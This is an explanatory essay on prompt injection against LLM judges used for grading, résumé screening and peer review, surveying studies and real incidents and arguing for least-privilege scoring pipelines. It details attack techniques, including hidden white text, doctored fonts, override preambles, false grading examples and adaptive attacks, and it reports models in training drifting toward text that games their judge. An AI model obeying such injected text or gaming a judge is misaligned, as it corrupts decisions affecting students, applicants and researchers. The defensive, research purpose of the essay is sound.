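# Limiting the damage a manipulated LLM judge can do

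## What LLM judges decide and how they are manipulated

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates a piece of work and returns a score, a label, a ranking or a decision. Employers use them to screen résumés, teachers to mark essays, journal reviewers to assess papers, and AI developers to compare models and reward them in training. The text being evaluated, called the submission, may come from a student, a job applicant, a scientist or another model.

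*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes LLM judging as a function, *R* = *P*(*X*, *C*). *X* is the submission or set of submissions, *C* is the context for the evaluation (the task, the criteria, perhaps some marked examples), *P* is the model and *R* is the result. With one submission, the model gives an absolute assessment. With two it picks the better, and with more it can rank them. *R* may also include written reasons, which are much of the purpose of peer review. A whole verdict is a single overall score or decision that the model gives directly.

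The operator of the judge writes *C*, the person who wants a good *R* writes *X*, and the model receives both as text. A human examiner who finds a note in an essay demanding full marks knows that the candidate wrote it, but a language model has learned to follow instructions in its input and may fail to separate the operator's from the candidate's. The operator can't block text from strangers, because the judge's job is to read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes the same point about research funding, where the application itself is the document that an adversary controls. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1 with 100 ninth-grade essays and found that strongly worded orders inside an essay could override a simple, unprotected grading prompt.

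### Kinds of attack and kinds of harm

Prompt injection is text that someone places in a submission to change the behavior of the model that reads it. For example, a student might add a line to an essay in white type on a white page, asking for the top grade. The white type hides the line from human readers, but the model still reads it.

An instruction injection is a command to the model, such as a faint line near the top of a résumé telling it to recommend the candidate. A data injection supplies false or hidden facts instead, such as a concealed professional certificate, so a filter that looks for commands will miss it. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) documents both kinds in real résumés. According to research cited in *ResumeShield* (2026), invented qualifications can work more reliably than commands because many screening systems sort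 a résumé into fields before they score it.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defense or refines it using the defense's responses. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of automatic grading, describes one in which a second language model writes a single passage to append to every student's answer, receives the resulting grades, and revises the passage. The rules forbid this model from answering the exam questions, so any improvement has to come from manipulating the grader.

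A design's blast radius is the most harm that one successful manipulation can cause. Suppose an LLM judge marks essays out of 100 and would give one essay 40 without manipulation. A successful injection can add up to 60 marks. If ordinary code caps essays without references at 50, and this essay has none, the same injection can add at most 10. The judge is equally easy to manipulate in both cases, so the chance of an attack succeeding and the damage it does need separate estimates.

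An injection in one submission can also cause other submissions to get wrong scores. If a judge has ten places to award, an undeserved award leaves one fewer place for deserving submissions. If it reads several submissions together, text in one can interfere with the comparison directly. An attacker would then want the model to follow instructions to criticize as well as instructions to praise, and there is evidence that models do. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) gave 180 medical manuscripts to GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4, recorded each recommendation, and then hid an instruction in the file to give the opposite one. The recommendation changed in 608 of 720 cases, with rates ranging from 57.2% for Claude to 100% for DeepSeek. Because the models had initially recommended accepting nearly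 every manuscript, 550 of the changes were from acceptance to rejection. The models read the manuscripts one at a time, so the experiment did not test whether text in one submission can lower another's score.

A manipulated judge can also mislead or hijack the person or program that uses its output. In August 2026, the technology news site Techdirt quoted a warning from the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel that invisible instructions in a legal brief could bias a summary, skew a compliance check or nudge a triage system. These harms can occur even if the LLM judge gives no score. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in versions of a urology paper and hid a recommendation to accept it. Three older models (Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini) went from recommending acceptance in no cases to recommending it in nearly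 all. The rate at which they caught all the flaws planted in the methods section also fell from 56.3% to 25.6%, so an editor who ignored the recommendation and read only the comments would still have had a worse account of the paper.

### Attempts in a court and in journals

In late July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer who was suing a weight-loss surgery group in Connecticut filed court papers containing hidden text in white three-point type. The text instructed any AI model reading the filing to agree with it. As Koebler reported in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026), someone working for the court noticed odd patches of white space and looked closer. The court does not use AI to process documents, so the attempt could not have worked there. The judge, Walter Spader Jr., still issued a 14-page sanction decision, comparing the hidden text to an automated agent that covertly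 contacts a juror during a trial. The plaintiff told Koebler that the text was an "audit" of the court's systems. The wording fits that explanation poorly, because an auditor could have checked whether an AI was reading the filing by requesting a harmless sign rather than a favorable result.

Scientists had been hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts for at least a year by then. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) discusses 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv in July 2025. One author planned to withdraw their paper. Another gave much the same excuse as the Connecticut plaintiff, that the prompt was a legitimate test of whether reviewers were following the rules. Lin treats the practice as research misconduct.

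The most blatant case was published in October 2026 in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal. The article, by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China, contained a prompt to disregard earlier instructions, praise the paper and leave out anything negative. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor in Montreal, flagged it on LinkedIn, as Jones recounted in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (2026). The publisher investigated and retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies, as Times Higher Education reported on November 19 in *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). The authors had confirmed inserting the prompt into a revised manuscript, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), which draws on other outlets' reporting.

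Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports another case, a preprint with an instruction hidden in a figure in tiny type that matched the color of the graph. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found it by searching for one word that such prompts tend to contain. These cases establish intent and show that editors and copyeditors can miss the text. They don't establish whether any of the prompts changed a decision, which depends on a reviewer having pasted the paper into a model. The counts also give little idea of how common the practice is, because a word search catches crude instruction injections but can miss a well-made data injection, which would look like part of the paper.

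### How far a whole verdict can move

Experiments can measure how much injections change reviews, which the scandals don't show. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, with and without an injection. They put the injection at the top of each paper in a doctored font. A human reader saw something like a copyright notice, but the underlying characters, which software extracts, spelled out an order to ignore previous instructions and review positively. For each model, Li and colleagues took the papers it had scored below 8 out of 10 without the injection and counted how many now reached 8, which they treat as acceptance level.

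| Model | Papers below 8 before injection (range over the three sets) | Of those, raised to 8 or more: NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28–70% | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38–61% | 52.8% | 57.7% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79–91% | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99–100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88–97% | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 53–100% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
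| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 14–47% | 68.6% | 70.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 13–44% | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14–48% | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9–48% | 44.1% | 46.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6–29% | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% |

The twelfth model, Llama-3.3-70B, gave so few papers a score below 8 that its percentages are based on about twenty papers at most. Most of the twelve models are small or cheap versions, and all are less capable than the strongest models of December 2026.

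Newer models did not always resist manipulation better. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, from May 2026, did no better than a year-old model from the same family, while the GPT-5 models and Claude Haiku mostly resisted. Some of that resistance is due to strict grading. GPT-5.4-mini almost never gives a paper an 8, so its zeros for papers raised to that score are weaker evidence of resistance than they look, and its score still rose for 22.1% of the NeurIPS papers. The ICLR scale has no 7, so a paper at 6 needs to rise only one step to reach 8. Some of the small rises may also be noise, since Li and colleagues acknowledge that commercial models can vary a little from run to run even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

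For Gemini-3-Flash only, Li and colleagues also varied the attack, using the ICLR 2023 papers. An order at the top of the paper raised 67.1% of the low-scoring papers to 8 or more. The share was about half when the order was a quarter of the way down or in the middle, and 87.3% when it was at the very end. Repeating the order up to nine times did not steadily raise the success rate. Wording had the largest effect. A demand for one specific top score worked on every paper, while a ban on mentioning weaknesses worked on 31.6%. The order to be positive worked better alone (77.2%) than with the usual preamble about ignoring previous instructions (67.1%). The main comparison used the preamble and put the order at the top, so for Gemini-3-Flash at least, the table understates how well an author could do by trying a few variants.

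In *When Reject Turns into Accept*, Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of attacks, trying fifteen types on thirteen models. They hid the attack text in white one-point type on a document's last page. Some attacks disguised instructions with misspellings or symbols. Others recast the review as a different task, such as debugging a program, and a third group used invented evidence and endorsements, which is closer to data injection. The 200 documents included 125 rejected papers and 30 conference templates with no scientific content, but the five commercial models received only 50 of the 200. Each model scored seven criteria from 0 to 5, and the total out of 35 determined the decision.

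Mistral Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters, was the most affected. Its acceptance rate rose by 86 percentage points under one attack. The rate for Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, rose by as much as 82 points. Size was a poor predictor of vulnerability, since the similar-sized Qwen3 barely moved under most attacks, although one raised its acceptance rate by 37.5 points. Among the commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted the most, by 13 points, and GPT-5 accepted no additional papers under any of the fifteen attacks. Some attacks backfired, such as a false claim that a workshop had unanimously praised the paper, which lowered the paper's average score with several models, including GPT-5.

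One attack raised Mistral Small's average total by 13.95 points. Each criterion can contribute at most 5 points, so the injection must have moved at least three of the seven. Dividing a judgment into parts therefore gives little protection when one hidden passage can influence all of them. GPT-5's clean record comes from a fixed list of attacks that Sahoo and colleagues ran on every model, so it does not show how GPT-5 would fare against an adaptive attack.

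Some readers of this evidence would respond by hardening the model. If GPT-5 accepts no extra papers under any of fifteen attacks, including the one that raised Mistral Small's acceptance rate by 86 points, then better training, prompts and filters may make it safe enough to let a model give the whole verdict. More pessimistic readers expect that some injection will eventually get through and that the attacker will then control the whole verdict. They would have the model answer only narrow questions in a fixed format and have ordinary code compute the score. The most cautious would deny the model the final decision and leave anything consequential to fixed rules and people, much as the Connecticut court was already doing when the hidden text arrived.

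## The case for hardening a judge that gives the whole verdict

A judge needs no redesign if it reliably treats a submission as material to assess and never as a source of instructions. A student could then write anything in an essay, even a demand for full marks, and the judge would assess it as part of the essay and probably mark it down. The school would keep the overall judgment it wanted a language model for, which can weigh a clumsy opening against an original argument without a written rule for doing so. It would also keep any accuracy advantage that whole verdicts have over scores built from parts.

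Engineers have solved this kind of problem before by separating commands from data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes how early phone networks carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice, so a toy whistle with the right pitch could get people free calls. Moving the signals to a separate channel fixed this. Similarly, text typed into a database's search box could act as a command until programmers began sending the command and the text as separate inputs. Hardening aims at the same separation inside a language model, but a database enforces the separation in code, while a model has to learn it from examples and may learn it incompletely.

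### How to harden a judge

The method with the least overhead is to mark off the untrusted text. The operator's code puts the submission between two fixed markers and, outside them, instructs the model to treat everything between them as material to judge. The code must first delete any copies of the markers from the submission. Otherwise a candidate could write the closing marker and follow it with text that looks like the operator's instructions. In *ResumeShield*, a program for protecting résumé screeners, this method adds only about 55 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) to each prompt.

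An operator can go further by listing common tricks, such as a false rubric or a new role for the grader, and telling the model to disregard them, or by repeating after the submission that only the original rubric counts. The warning's position may matter. *Important You should give me full credits!* measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in an experiment on one small model, Qwen3-4B. A warning placed before the student's answer reduced attention to an injected instruction by 54.5%. Two warnings placed after the answer reduced it by about 28% and 32%, although they drew about as much attention themselves as the earlier warning, or more. The researchers attribute this to the model having already taken in the instruction by the time it reaches a late warning. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model will do, so this result only hints at where to place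 a warning.

Filters change the text before the judge receives it. ResumeShield's filters keep only what a browser would display, delete invisible characters, replace lookalike letters from other alphabets, and blank out phrases that match known injections. A guard is a separate model that does a similar job more flexibly, by classifying each submission as clean or suspicious. An operator can also run a guard on the judge's written reasons, because a manipulated judge sometimes writes that it is following an updated instruction.

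All of these leave the judge itself unchanged. Chen and colleagues instead trained the model to keep instructions and data apart. Their method, StruQ, reserves special tokens to separate the operator's prompt from the data, and a program strips those tokens from anything a user supplies. They started with models not yet trained to follow instructions and used two kinds of training example. Some had an instruction only in the prompt, and the correct response followed it. Others also had an instruction in the data, which the correct response ignored. With Llama and Mistral models of the time, every hand-written attack they tried succeeded less than 2% of the time. Automated attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, StruQ cut the success rate from 97% to 9% for an attack in which a language model drafts and revises the injection, but only from 97% to 58% for one that searches for effective strings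 using the target model's gradients.

SecAlign, one of the later training methods that built on this, rewards a model for ignoring injected instructions. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that it greatly reduces attack success on standard benchmarks, even for attacks not seen in training. An employer who rents a model over the internet usually can't retrain it this way, so they depend on what the developer has done. OpenAI, for example, used a related scheme with several levels of authority in GPT-4o mini.

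A newer option is a decision model, a judge trained only to decide. TypeSafe released one called Jev in September 2026, and many others followed. A decision model receives a text and a question with fixed answers (yes or no, a choice from a list, or a score) and returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. It can't chat or use tools, so one might hope it is less likely to follow instructions in the text it judges.

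### A test on 3,000 student answers

In *Important You should give me full credits!* (June 2026), researchers at Michigan State University tested warnings and guard models on student work. They used 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. Five models graded the answers against a rubric, with and without an added passage. The researchers assumed that a student cheating in an exam would not know the questions or the rubric in advance, so each passage had to work on any question.

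The researchers used three families of attack. The first consisted of hand-written orders, short passages that, for instance, announced a more generous rubric or cast the grader as a lenient teacher. The second was the adaptive attack, in which a language model revises a passage after seeing the grades it earns. For the third, the researchers put 32 invented grading examples before the student's answer. Each example gave an answer full marks and glowing reasons regardless of its quality, and one of the answers was blank. These examples contain no orders, which makes them closer to data injection.

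The table gives the share of answers whose score rose and the average change as a percentage of the grading scale. Both figures are averages over the four subjects.

| Grader | Hand-written orders | Machine-revised passage | False grading examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77% rose, +23 | 28% rose, +2 | 65% rose, +10 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 88% rose, +43 | 49% rose, +15 | 60% rose, +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% rose, −2 | 2% rose, −4 | 47% rose, +14 |
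| Qwen3-4B | 60% rose, +21 | 44% rose, +14 | 85% rose, +43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% rose, +61 | 62% rose, +20 | 81% rose, +36 |

Across all models, attacks and subjects, 56.9% of attempts raised the score. The worst result for a commercial model was on earth science, where hand-written orders raised Gemini-3-Flash's scores by an average of 76% of the scale, or about three points out of four. Any rise counted as a success, and grades can vary a little between runs, so the smaller success rates probably include some luck. For example, GPT-5-mini had a 28% success rate, but the average gain was tiny and statistically significant in only one of the four subjects.

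Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes close to what supporters of hardening want, since students who gave it orders lost marks on average. But the false examples, which contained no orders for it to refuse, raised nearly half of its scores. GPT-5-mini shows that a good record on one task may not carry over to another. In the peer-review experiment by Li, Xiong and colleagues, an injection lifted only 7% to 8% of its low-scoring papers to acceptance level, while here hand-written orders raised its grade for 77% of answers. The two measures differ, since crossing a threshold is harder than gaining a point, but an operator who had seen only the first result would have badly underestimated how easily GPT-5-mini could be manipulated here.

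The machine-revised passage did worse than the hand-written orders against every model. This is weak evidence about adaptive attacks in general, because the attacking model received only scores, with no information about why a passage had failed. It also revised the passage against a single grader, Gemini-3-Flash, so the passage wasn't tuned to the other four.

Adding warnings to the prompt changed grades on ordinary answers by less than 1% on average, but how much they helped varied by model and attack. The success rate of hand-written orders fell from 60% to 23% against Qwen3-4B, from 77% to 54% against GPT-5-mini, and only from 100% to 95% against Llama. The warnings did little against the false examples. Qwen3-4B still raised 84% of the scores and Claude 40%, while GPT-5-mini raised 73%, slightly more than without the warnings.

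PIGuard, the better of two leading guard models, did much more, catching 94% of the hand-written orders, 88% of the machine-revised passages and 78% of the false examples. With PIGuard in front of the grader, the false examples succeeded between 15% and 23% of the time, depending on the grader, and the average gain fell to between 4% and 9% of the scale. The other guard, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of the hand-written orders but only 7% of the machine-revised passages and 3% of the false examples, so a test on familiar attacks alone would have ranked it first.

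These results overstate the benefit of guard models, because the researchers assumed that every flagged answer got back the score it would have earned without the injection. A real school would have to clean the answer or give it to a teacher, and some of the flagged answers would be honest. Going by its figures, PIGuard wrongly flagged about 0.3% of honest answers in the test on hand-written orders. If 1% of submissions carry an injection, roughly the rate that *ResumeShield* cites for real résumés, about a quarter of the flagged submissions would be honest.

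### Filters and fences in résumé screening

*ResumeShield* appears to offer a much better result. For the paper, Jay Barach generated 104 artificial résumés and put injections in 72 of them, placing the text in nine different ways. Half of the injections used well-known wordings, and half used paraphrases that Barach chose to slip past the filter. An attack counted as successful if the screener obeyed it, the score rose by more than 10 points out of 100, or the candidate moved up to the best category.

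| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Blanking out known phrases | 61.1% |
| Removing text that a browser would not show | 33.3% |
| All filters together | 16.7% |
| Fence alone | 0% |
| Fence and all filters | 0% |

The zeros follow from how Barach built the test. The screener is a short program that imitates a language model. It sets aside the operator's instructions and the fenced résumé, then searches the remaining text for orders. If it finds one, it awards 100 points; otherwise, it scores the fenced résumé on merit. An order inside the fence therefore can't affect the result, however persuasive it might be to a real model. Barach acknowledges this and expects real models to respect a fence only partly.

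He maintains that fences would still rank ahead of filters, but the experiment can't support that either. If a real model obeyed more than one in six of the fenced orders, the fence alone would let through more attacks than the filters, which let through 16.7%. The grading study gives some reason to expect such failures. One of the warnings it tested was a fence of this kind, and another combined that fence with the other warnings. With the tested warnings in place, GPT-5-mini still raised more than half of its scores under hand-written orders.

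The filter figures are more informative, because whether a filter removes a phrase doesn't depend on the imaginary screener. A separate detector flagged 68 of the 72 injected résumés and no clean ones, and the four it missed all contained paraphrased orders in visible text. It caught every résumé with hidden text, whatever the text said, because the hiding itself was detectable. A candidate could escape detection by leaving the order visible, but then any recruiter who opened the file might read it.

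This constrains cheats only if someone opens the file and the software can tell what a reader would see. ResumeShield doesn't yet handle PDF or word-processor files, which many applicants use. A doctored font like the one in the peer-review experiment would also let a candidate avoid choosing between hidden and visible text. A false qualification in ordinary type would pass both the filters and the fence, since the screener is supposed to read qualifications.

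### Judges that mostly resisted

In two other studies, the judges already resisted most of the injections tested. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, grade short science answers. They replaced the students' answers with fixed strings, including orders to mark the answer correct and passages imitating the format of a score. The model classified over 90% of these as irrelevant, contradictory or outside the subject.

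That test is easy because an order sent alone gives the grader no answer to award marks for, whereas a real cheat would add the order to a weak answer and hope for a few more points. Deng and colleagues also used no optimized attacks. Their most revealing failure came from the single word "solution", which the model marked correct 4.6% of the time and partly correct another 5%. In one case it praised the student for an explanation that it had apparently put together from the reference answer. Separating instructions from data would not fix that, because the word contains no instruction.

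Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran a harder test on more recent models. He compared 14 decision models with four generative judges, which are ordinary language models that write out their verdict. Each judge had to pick the better response in 300 pairs from two standard benchmarks, and Subramanian added one of three passages to the worse response. The passages were a note telling the evaluator that someone had verified the response, a fake system message ordering the judge to choose it, and a claim by the response's author to have checked every step. Every judge's prompt included a warning to ignore instructions and claims about grading. The table shows how often each passage turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, for some of the judges.

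| Judge | Note to the evaluator | Fake system message | Author's own claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| DReX-Max (decision model) | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 23.3% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
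| Kev-4B (decision model) | 32.2% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| Mercury-Decide (decision model) | 49.0% | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Training a model only to decide did not reliably protect it from manipulation. The note to the evaluator reversed at most 4.7% of the correct verdicts for each of five decision models, about as few as for the generative judges, but between 16.7% and 49.0% for each of the other nine. Accuracy was not a reliable guide to resistance, since Mercury-Decide was among the most accurate decision models and the most easily fooled by the note. In the Kev family, the note reversed more verdicts as model size increased, from 23% for the smallest model to 32% for the middle one and 36% for the largest.

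Still, a decision model may be better than a generative judge of the same size. Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model from the family Kev-4B was built on, lost 77.3% of its correct verdicts to the note. Small judges of either kind seem to be the main weakness.

The generative judges' results are the best evidence for hardening. With only a warning in the prompt, four commercial judges lost at most 5% of their correct verdicts to any passage. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy even rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the wrong response contained the note, probably because the model treated the boast as a reason for suspicion. But all three passages were fixed in advance, and each was an order or an assurance. None resembled the false grading examples that raised nearly half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores.

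### Attackers who can keep trying

A low success rate applies only to the attacks that were tested, and an attacker can write others. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that were supposed to keep secrets, using a program that writes injections, analyzes the responses and revises its approach over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine sets of defenses, every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, with their default safety settings, each gave up all their secrets within ten rounds, even though GPT-5.4 hardly ever yielded to the fixed injection in the peer-review experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also gave up all its secrets.

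One defense, ordinary code that checked each response before the user received it, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. An operator who lets a model give the whole verdict can't copy that solution directly, because code can search a message for a known secret, but an undeserved 9 out of 10 looks the same as a deserved one.

Keeping a secret is a different task from judging, and the attacker in that study had far more feedback than a student gets. But the same pattern appears beyond that task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defenses against prompt injection. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) proposes its own filter but concedes that the most advanced automated attacks can break all existing defenses.

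In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw models in training drift toward text designed to get high scores from the judge, so they added a rule and formatting guardrails against such text to the prompt of their strongest judge. Some of the models they then trained still produced text that got undeserved high scores from that judge.

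Supporters of hardening can reply that a school only needs cheating to be a bad bet, even if it sometimes works. For the essay that deserves 40 marks out of 100, an injection with a 2% chance of raising the mark to 100 has an expected gain of 1.2 marks, which is too little to justify risking a misconduct hearing. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, students who inserted an order to the grader would have lost marks on average, even without getting caught. A student in an exam also gets only one attempt and never sees the grader's prompt, so they can't revise an injection over hundreds of rounds.

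The strength of this reply depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 50% on the 35th attempt and reaches 87% by the 100th. A researcher who can run a manuscript through the same commercial model the judge uses may get that many attempts before submitting, and a model in training gets far more.

Attempts by different people aren't independent either. A 2% average could mean that every wording works one time in fifty, or that one wording in fifty works nearly every time. In the second case, the first student to find a working wording can share it with the whole class, and testing a fixed list of injections can miss it. The note changed none of DReX-Max's roughly 250 correct verdicts. This is good evidence that this note works less than about 1.2% of the time on similar material, but almost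 no evidence about how often a different note would work.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on what is at stake. A 2% rate may be tolerable for weekly homework, where each mark counts for little and a teacher can recheck flagged answers. With a research grant, one successful manipulation can win the whole award, because the design doesn't limit what a manipulated judge can give.

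## The case for letting the model answer questions while code computes the score

A funder can limit the damage by assuming that some applicant will eventually fool the model and designing the assessment so that fooling it gains little. The model answers only narrow questions, such as whether the application includes a budget for equipment, and code computes the score from the answers. An applicant may still trick the model into a wrong answer, but the application can't change the questions, their weights or the arithmetic, because the model doesn't control them.

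A rubric is a list of weighted questions. A criterion verdict is the model's yes/no answer to one question, and a computed score is the total that code calculates from these verdicts.

This design follows the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user has only the access that its job requires. For example, a program that prints payslips has no permission to change salaries, so a bug in it can't alter what anyone is paid.

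In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a version of this for AI assistants, called the dual LLM pattern. As Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, one model plans the task and uses tools but never reads text from strangers. A second model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them, and it can give the planning model a label in place of a result. The planning model can then ask for a message to go to "the address in box 1" without seeing the address, which might contain an injection.

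Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that training and filters alone will ever make a general-purpose assistant safe. They note that researchers have studied images designed to fool image classifiers for over a decade without finding a full solution. Their rule is that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. A judge can follow this rule more easily than an assistant because it does the same task every time. A person can write the plan in advance as a rubric and a short program, so the quarantined model is the only model in the system.

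### A scoring pipeline

The pseudocode below scores one submission.

```
rubric = load_rubric()     # questions and weights, fixed in advance

function score(submission):
    text   = visible_text(submission)
    points = 0
    for criterion in rubric:
        reply = new_model_call(          # no tools, no memory
            question = criterion.question,
            text     = text,
            format   = {met: true/false, quote: string})
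        accepted = reply.met
                   and length(reply.quote) >= 30
                   and text contains reply.quote
        if accepted:
            points = points + criterion.weight
        log(submission.id, criterion.id, reply, accepted)
    return 100 * points / total_weight(rubric)
```

Suppose a biology teacher uses this method to mark lab reports on plant growth, with four questions worth 25 marks each. The model answers whether the report states a hypothesis, describes a control group, gives measurements with units and discusses a source of error. A report that meets two of the four criteria gets 50. Each layer of the pipeline stops some attempts to manipulate that mark but not others.

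| Layer | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric fixed in advance | Text that announces new criteria or weights | Text that persuades the model to apply a criterion generously |
| Separate call for each submission | Text in one report that changes how the model reads another | Text that improves the answers about its own report |
| Separate call for each criterion | A wrong answer to one question influencing the next | A passage that works on every question |
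| True/false format | Impossible scores, and messages to whoever reads the verdict | A wrong "true" or "false" |
| Quotation check | A "true" based on invented evidence | A quotation that is irrelevant or dishonest |
| Score computed by code | A demand for a particular total | Enough wrong answers to reach that total |
| Log | Nothing at the time, though a teacher can later find and correct the mark | Manipulation that nobody looks for |

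Code can also add hard gates, conditions that cap or block a result whatever the model answers.

Using separate calls is called isolation, and it protects students from each other more than it protects the teacher from a cheat. Every call about a report still includes that report, so an order to answer "true" to everything has four chances to work. The teacher can reduce this risk by sending each question with only the relevant part of the report. If the question about sources of error comes with only the discussion section, an injection in the introduction can't affect the answer.

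The true/false format is an output schema, a fixed format that the model's reply has to fit. The software can enforce it with constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing among thousands of possible tokens. Constrained decoding removes every token that would break the format, so when the model reaches the verdict, it can write only "true" or "false". An injected instruction to award 1,000 marks can't put that number in the verdict, even if the model tries to obey it.

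### What a quotation proves

The grader in Deng and colleagues' study gave marks for the single word "solution". A quotation check would have refused those marks, because it requires the model to quote evidence from the student's answer and rejects a quotation as short as one word. Without a minimum length, even a quotation of "the" would match almost any report.

Code can confirm that a quotation is in the report, but not that it answers the question. Suppose a report has no control group, and an injection makes the model answer that it does. The model can quote "We watered every plant at nine each morning", which is in the report, and the student gets 25 marks. A second model call could receive only the question and the quotation and check whether the quotation answers the question. An injection elsewhere in the report wouldn't reach that call, but the student could still write a sentence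 designed to pass both calls.

The student could also write "We kept ten plants without fertilizer as a control" when no such plants existed. The model's answer would match the report, but the report would be false, and a teacher reading it would probably believe the claim too. If the student hid the sentence in white type, the check would reject it, provided the software can tell which text a reader would see.

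Quotations work only for questions where answering "true" earns marks. If the rubric deducts marks for copied passages, a cheat wants the model to answer "false". No quotation can prove that a report contains nothing copied.

The quotations also create a weakness. The verdict can only be "true" or "false", but the quotation is free text, so an injection could control its contents. This does no harm while code only searches for the words. But if the teacher later asks another model to summarize the log, that model will read the quotation and may follow any instruction in it. A safer version numbers the report's sentences and has the model return a number, which code uses to look up the sentence.

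Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a looser form of this check for a program that recommends products based on customer reviews. The model must cite a review passage for each advantage and drawback it lists, and the shopper reads the citations. They warn that reviewers could learn which passages the model tends to cite and write more like them. Citations also can't show why the model left out a rival product, so an injection that discredits a competitor might go unnoticed.

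### What one bad résumé can do to the others

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the isolated design a map-reduce pattern, after a method for processing large datasets. In the map step, a separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted result. In the reduce step, code combines the results, or another model does so after code has checked that they can't contain instructions. Suppose an assistant has to find the invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads every file and also writes the email, instructions in a malicious file could make it send other documents to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate call reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so the most an attacker can do is get the malicious file sent to accounts.

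The paper applies the pattern to a program that screens résumés. The simplest version puts all the résumés and the job requirements into one prompt. A candidate can then add instructions to their résumé telling the model to name them the best applicant, or to ignore everyone who has worked for a certain company. In the map-reduce version, the model reads each résumé in a separate call and either fills in a fixed form, with entries such as years of experience and degree, or scores the résumé against the criteria. Code then ranks the candidates. A dishonest candidate can still raise their own rank, which may push someone else off the shortlist, but they can't change how the model reads anyone else's résumé because each call includes only one.

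Some recruiters will also want a written comparison of the leading candidates. If one model reads all their résumés to write it, an applicant could copy phrases from the job advertisement to get into that group, then use an injection to influence the comparison. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a model that never sees the résumés write a template instead, such as "candidate X is the best because they have Y more years of experience". Quarantined models find each candidate's years of experience, and code does the subtraction and fills in the blanks. An applicant can still get a false number into the sentence but can't change the template's wording.

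The review program works similarly. A separate model call marks which of a few fixed points each review mentions, such as a good price or ease of use, and the program combines the marks for each product. A malicious review can get every point marked for its own product. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues answer that its author could have done the same with an ordinary glowing review. They make a similar point about résumés, since a particularly good one would also rise in the ranking.

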